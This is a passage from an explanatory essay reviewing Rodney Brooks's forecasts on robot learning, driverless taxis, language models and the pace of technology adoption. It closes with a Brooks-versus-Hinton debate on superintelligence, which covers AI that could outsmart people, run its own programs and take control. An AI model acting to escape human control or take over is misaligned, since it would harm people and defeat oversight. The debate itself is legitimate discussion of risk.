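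Abbeel, Sergey Levine and two colleagues trained a robot arm by trial and error for *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2016). Simpler controllers, which were given the positions of the objects, first learned each task by practice. A neural network then learned to produce the same behaviour from camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. It set the turning force of each motor in the arm. The robot learned to hang up a coat hanger, put a block into a shape-sorting toy, fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail and screw a cap onto a bottle.

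The network received no touch readings, although screwing on a cap seems to need touch. It learned what forces to apply because the robot had practised with real forces, which a film of human hands can't provide. But the robot had to train separately for each task, in a fairly controlled setting.

A robot foundation model is meant to pool such experience. A hand-written program for picking up shampoo bottles may be little use for bags of rice, but a network that has handled both may have learned something about lifting that helps with the next item. Abbeel was one of a large group of researchers who tested the idea in *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), using data from 22 kinds of robot. In laboratories with little data, a network trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often on average than the existing methods. In those with plenty of data, the same network did no better, and only a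 much larger one improved on the results.

Covariant applied the same idea in warehouses, where its robots picked goods out of bins. Recordings from one customer's robots could improve the network that other customers used. In March 2024 the company announced RFM-1, a network with 8 billion weights trained on text, images, video, robot actions and sensor readings. It could generate a video of the likely result of a planned movement, which could help a robot choose how to pick something up.

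Covariant's arms often used suction cups. Brooks notes that suction cups and soft parcel packaging have evolved together, because soft packages are easier and faster to grab with suction. Covariant's work is therefore good evidence that a learned system can handle many kinds of objects, but little evidence about whether robots can learn to use fingers.

### The shortage of robot data

Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist and a founder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, estimated the shortage of robot data in *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025). A person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. A thousand robots working around the clock would need a century to record that many hours of experience, although an hour of reading and an hour of robot work are hardly comparable. Goldberg proposes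 using conventional engineering to make robots useful now, then collecting data while they work. This is close to Brooks's view of how to build a robot that sells, but under Goldberg's plan robots would rely more on learning later.

Levine, a leading advocate of robot learning and a founder of the robot-learning company Physical Intelligence, shares Brooks's doubt about relying on videos of people. In his essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025), he compared simulations and such videos to sporks, which serve as both spoon and fork but aren't very good as either. He thinks these sources can supplement data from real robots but can't replace it. Levine expects large numbers of working robots to supply the missing data, whereas Brooks thinks researchers must first find out how to measure and record touch.

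Some companies are already collecting data with robots on a large scale. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot 'Robot Park'* that the humanoid maker Apptronik, working with Google DeepMind, opened a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin for this purpose.

### What robots could do in 2026

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 turns images and spoken or written instructions into movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), which introduced the model in July, doesn't list touch among its inputs. The model can control a five-fingered hand with 22 separate directions of movement. A smaller version can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. This supports Abbeel's expectation that skills can carry over from one robot to another.

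The results with fingers were uneven. According to DeepMind's figures, reported in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It succeeded 40% of the time at a task with a ziplock bag and 32% at one with a dustpan. The gap between the two bulb tasks is roughly what Brooks would predict, since people putting in a bulb feel for the point where the threads catch. But without a comparison robot that uses touch, the cause could just as easily be poor precision or too few examples.

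Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced the next version on 10 November. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks. According to a Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success rates rose from 0 to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and from 0 to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. These are large gains in contact-heavy tasks. The product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, now advertises "human-level dexterity", which Parada had described as a goal in July. That is an exaggeration, because the model still failed at the dustpan task about half the time.

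The same model controlled Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success. DeepMind hasn't disclosed the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. Apptronik's chief executive said that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line, after a few weeks of extra training, 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*.

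The success rate is hard to interpret without the missing numbers. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. With 960 successes in 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%. Even then, if the figure applies to single brackets and a container needs ten, about a third of the containers would have at least one failure. The trial partly tests reliability but hardly tests fine touch, since stiff metal brackets are much easier to handle than matches or shirt buttons.

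None of this directly tests Brooks's claim about video of human hands, because DeepMind also trains with data from robots. Figure's plan depends more directly on Brooks being wrong, but collecting video doesn't show whether a robot trained without touch data can work reliably. To show that, Figure would have to train a robot that way and report how often it succeeds at jobs like picking a match out of a box.

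A larger test of reliability may come from GXO, a logistics company. It plans to put up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). GXO will be able to count how often a worker has to step in and judge whether the robots are worth their cost.

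## Brooks's dated predictions and his doubts about general intelligence

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to score them every New Year's Day for 32 years, until just after his 95th birthday. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) explained that he did this because the press and the public were drawing all sorts of conclusions from hype, such as that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021 he said it annoyed him when people made predictions that failed and everyone forgot them. Heater, in his notes for Automated with Brian Heater, calls the scorecard an important progress report on hype cycles.

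Brooks uses three labels to date his predictions. "NET 2028" means "no earlier than 2028", "BY 2028" means that something will have happened by then, and "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050. When a year arrives, he colours the prediction to show whether it was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In January 2025 he added "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived but fall short of what companies had promised, mostly because people are still helping behind the scenes.

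The labels make his record look better than it is. A NET forecast counts as accurate even if the predicted event comes late or never happens. Of the 18 entries on cars, 15 are NET forecasts and three are NIML, and only one also has a BY date, so nearly all could fail only if the technology arrived early. For example, Brooks forecast that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so the forecast is safe, although he now thinks it was probably "wildly optimistic".

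Still, he was more cautious than the industry. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reprints 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true.

In a July post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) marked seven more entries early because he considered the results already certain. He had got one wrong, having expected tourists to be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026. That left 19 entries open, five of them NIML ("not in my lifetime") and none due before 2030. He also retired the long tables, but his annual updates will continue in a shorter form, alongside five forecasts from March 2025 about where technologies will stand by 2036.

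### Driverless taxis

In 2018 Brooks predicted that, before 2032, no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere, even within a limited area. In 2021 Fridman asked him when a passenger could travel between any two points in San Francisco without a driver, and he answered "certainly not 10 years from now".

In January 2024 Brooks wrote that a driverless taxi service like the one he had forecast had looked close until "the dirty laundry came out". General Motors' company Cruise had admitted that people were intervening a few per cent of the time. A year later he wrote that Waymo, which began inside Google, had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the one he had forecast, eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he didn't accept that it was driverless. Remote staff can tell a Waymo to ignore a dead traffic light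 or to turn left instead of right, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs like shutting a door that a passenger left open.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much this help matters. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so they could act more decisively.

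Brooks's doubts about the economics are reasonable, because a company saves money on drivers only if each remote worker can look after many cars, and Waymo doesn't publish how often its staff step in. In January 2023 he thought self-driving taxis were "decades away from profitability", according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023). But his 2018 prediction was about whether the service would exist, and passengers in San Francisco can now use something very like it.

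His July post makes the 2032 entry harder to defend. He had also forecast that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. He relaxed the test for this forecast to count services with remote helpers, as long as no safety driver sits in the front. He still marked it as accurate, 18 months early, because Waymo had five cities in 2025, planned ten for 2026 and was very unlikely to grow fivefold in 2027. This is fair, since the relaxed test made the forecast easier to prove wrong. But if the same test applies to the 2032 entry, which requires only one city, that entry was wrong by about eight years.

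If Waymo kept doubling the number of cities it serves every year, it would have 20 in 2027 and 40 in 2028, and would pass 50 in 2029. It may well not keep up that pace. By July 2026 it had pulled its cars off freeways after several safety incidents, and on 4 July they helped cause an hours-long traffic jam across northern San Francisco. Its only real US competitor, Amazon's Zoox, served small parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas.

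Brooks was also wrong about how driverless cars would spread. He told Fridman he had expected them to appear first on campuses and in gated communities, and to have dedicated lanes on Highway 101, much as driverless airport trains have fenced tracks and platform doors. Waymo has expanded mainly on ordinary city streets.

### The next big thing

Brooks's best-known successful forecast about machine learning was that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He added in 2018 that somebody was already working on it and had published papers. In January 2023 he thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A year later he decided that it was clearly language models. The key paper behind them, *Attention Is All You Need*, had appeared in June 2017, six months before his forecast.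 In January 2026 he admitted that he had been lucky with the date and hadn't known it would be language models.

The timing was impressive, but a language model is itself a deep neural network, as Brooks explains in the same post. The paper introduced an important new way to arrange such a network but didn't move beyond deep learning, so the entry deserves about half marks. Brooks also predicted in the 2018 table that newspapers would be announcing the end of the deep learning era by 2020, and that investors would want something more than deep learning from 2021. Instead, deep learning went much further than it had in 2018.

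### A mouse, a dog and a child

Three of Brooks's predictions concern machine minds. He forecast an AI system "with an ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse no earlier than 2030. He complained that every day is the same for current systems, whereas a mouse's experience carries over from one day to the next. He expected a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He answered NIML ("not in my lifetime") for a robot that understands its own existence, or that of people, as a six-year-old understands people.

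All three were still open in July 2026, with their dates unchanged. The best guide to his current thinking on the mouse prediction is his related prediction of a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't fall into repeated patterns. He had expected people to be using one by 2025. In January 2024 he credited language models with avoiding repeated patterns, and in January 2026 he admitted he had been too optimistic about long-term context. He thinks language models need a separate memory of events and probably a way to keep updating the network.

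Brooks told Fridman that machines can certainly think, because people are machines, but that people may not be clever enough to build one that thinks as they do. In 2021 he was betting that researchers were "still missing a whole lot". He seems to see general intelligence as closer to living as an animal does than to passing a set of exams, so a program could prove any number of theorems without coming closer to passing his tests. The weakness of this view is that he has never said exactly how to tell whether a system has reached the level of a mouse.

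### Performance and competence

Brooks gave most of his reasons for doubt in a 2017 essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, and still relies on them. One of the sins is assuming that a machine that does one thing well has all the abilities of a person who can do it. In WBUR's *'We Hardly Understand Anything'*, he gave the example of a chess program that can't play any other game. It also can't coach a player, as a grandmaster can.

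In his May 2025 essay, Brooks applied the argument to language models. People who talk fluently can usually reason as well, so users assume that a fluent program can too. He compared this to a con by a fast talker, and wrote that language models can only predict likely next words and cannot reason or tell true from false.

Results from 2026 overturn that claim. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. That month Anthropic and then OpenAI also released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Fluent language alone can't produce a proof in which every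 step has to follow. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The chess comparison is also outdated, since a single language model can write software, do mathematics and explain a chess move. But the warning still applies across very different kinds of task, and Google DeepMind's trouble with the dustpan is an example.

### Text that only sounds right

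Brooks separately objects that predicting likely words produces something that sounds like an answer without guaranteeing that it is correct. Newsweek's *The Myth Buster* puts his view in terms of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who has to think he knows the truth, and a bullshitter, who doesn't.

He found this out when he first used ChatGPT. He was adapting an old compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, for Apple's M1 chips. ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions with the names of the library functions to call. The names looked just like Apple's, but the linker, the tool that joins pieces of a program, reported that the functions didn't exist. When he asked for the documentation, ChatGPT apologised. Lawyers have also submitted briefs with precedents that a language model had made up.

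In his story the linker caught the mistake, and a coding agent can now use the linker too. It writes the code, runs it, reads the error and tries again. Lean checks proofs in a similar way. This helps explain why language models have done so well in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check the answer. Training also helps, because developers use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. "Predicting the next word" therefore describes only part of how a current model learns. A legal brief is harder to check, and Brooks's warning still applies there.

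He partly anticipated this in one of his newer forecasts, which says that companies will surround language models with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in". In January 2026 he called coding assistants a great example of this and conceded "real progress" in a "high impact, but narrow use field". By the end of the year, their use was no longer narrow.

### When growth runs out

Another of the sins is exponentialism, the belief that something which has been doubling will continue to double. Brooks explained in May 2025 why computers are a poor guide to the price of robots. A digital circuit only has to detect whether a current is flowing, so engineers could keep halving the current. They did this about 22 times, cutting it by a factor of roughly 4 million. A robot, however it is designed, still has to lift the same box. Brooks guesses that robots might be four times as large as they need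 to be, which would leave room for two halvings.

Nothing in 2026 contradicts this, but the argument is about hardware and is little evidence of how far software can go. Hardware has surprised Brooks too, and he admits that he didn't foresee the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, which is growth of about 38% a year.

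*Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (Brooks, 2026), an essay of 8 November, is his latest version of the argument and also covers AI. It compares neural networks and reinforcement learning to steam power. Steam began by pumping water out of mines in 1712. It later drove factories, trains and ocean-going ships, and from 1884 turbines that generate electricity. Around 1900 it stopped producing new breakthroughs, because it was the wrong technology for cars and aircraft.

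Brooks makes his largest concession in this essay. He writes that the two learning methods are having "tremendous success after success", and that nobody knows when they will run out or how far they can go. That uncertainty is a good reason to fund research on alternatives, as he recommends, but not to think that general intelligence is far away. Steam transformed the world for nearly two centuries before it ran out, and if today's methods last even another decade, they could achieve a great deal.

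### From demonstration to daily use

Brooks (2018) names his seventh sin in *Roboticist Rodney Brooks gives his predictions up to 2050* as underestimating how long people take to adopt a technology after a successful demonstration. Brooks (2026) expands on this in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He writes that a research idea usually takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype can appear within months. Software typically needs 20 years or more to spread widely, hardware takes longer still, and changes to the whole economy happen at yet another speed. He thinks people go wrong when they assume one of these moves at the speed of another.

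In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks gives the example of a field he contributed to 40 years earlier, which took 30 years to start becoming practical and is now central to drones and agricultural robots.

Cars are his usual example. Ernst Dickmanns had one driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and Brooks rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. He told the technology writer Om Malik, in an interview excerpted in FlowingData's *iRobot founder with a practical view of AI and robotics* (2025), that people underestimate the "long tail" of the natural environment, the huge number of individually rare situations that a car will eventually meet. Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Heater a similar explanation, saying that the core technology had existed for years and that the slow part was proving it was safe.

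Of Brooks's doubts, this one has held up best for machines that move, but it has held up much less well for software. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within three years hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. Brooks could fairly answer that trying a chatbot is easier than rebuilding a business around one, which he expects to take decades. But agents that can do a day's programming may speed up that rebuilding too, and his older examples, such as the slow spread of Linux, come from a time when people had to do all the work themselves.

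Brooks still sees value in ambition. When Fridman asked whether people have to believe in the impossible to achieve it, Brooks said "absolutely" and pointed out that only 66 years separated the first powered flight from the Moon landing. He judges ambitious projects by whether anyone has already shown that the parts work. SpaceX's reusable rockets looked feasible to him because others had already landed rockets vertically, but nobody had demonstrated much of what the Hyperloop, a proposed high-speed transport system in tubes, would need. He has since marked the Hyperloop question as settled because the last of the Hyperloop companies went out of business.

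### Brooks and Hinton on superintelligence

On WBUR in 2016, Brooks dismissed fears of superintelligent robots, saying that robots weren't yet even poorly intelligent. He thought scientists and engineers outside AI misunderstood it because they judged a computer's performance as they would a person's. In the title of an essay from around the start of 2018, listed on Robohub, he says that AI isn't uniquely powerful enough to need controlling. He doesn't seem to have changed his mind. In *iRobot Founder*, Meriwether-Hocker (2025) repeats the conclusion from Malik's interview that people "will do just fine" in a world full of robots and AI.

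Geoffrey Hinton is harder to dismiss as an outsider, since he did much of the work behind deep learning. He left Google in May 2023 so he could warn about AI, and returned to Abbeel's The Robot Brains Podcast on 10 May. According to the description of that episode, *Geoff Hinton Returns* (2023), he and Abbeel discussed whether AI is smarter than people, what regulation could do and how human and artificial intelligence might merge.

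Hinton gave his argument in more detail in other interviews. Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, reported that Hinton believed AI could wipe out humanity and compared its arrival to aliens landing without people quite noticing because they spoke such good English. The day before Abbeel's episode came out, the presenter of Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023) introduced Hinton as someone who thought the threat might be more urgent than climate change. According to MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, Hinton worried that AI could learn to write and run its own programs, and he didn't expect competing companies and countries to stop. "Smart things can outsmart us," he said. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he said that nobody really knew what would happen and that he was just sounding the alarm.

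Brooks could answer by citing Hinton's 2016 prediction that software would make radiology obsolete within five years. Radiologists are still at work, as The Star's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* (2025) points out. On Brooks's view, Hinton had seen a program read scans well and concluded that it could do the whole job, and he was now making the same leap from fluent conversation to an AI takeover. Brooks could add that new technologies spread slowly, so people would have time to notice trouble and correct it.

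Hinton could reply that Brooks's 2016 argument depended on a gap that has since narrowed a lot, at least for software. AI agents now write and run their own programs, as Hinton feared. A system wouldn't need hands, or the continuous life of a mouse, to do serious harm through computers, and a company can copy software to new machines much faster than Waymo can enter new cities. Hinton's forecast about radiologists allowed too little time, but that is weak evidence that the danger isn't real.

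Hinton has the stronger case about what machines can do. A capable system wouldn't necessarily try to take control, but Brooks can no longer rely on machines being too stupid to try. He needs a reason to think that people could keep such a system under control. His nearest attempt is his forecast that engineers will constrain language models, but he says nobody has yet invented the mechanisms to do this for most uses.
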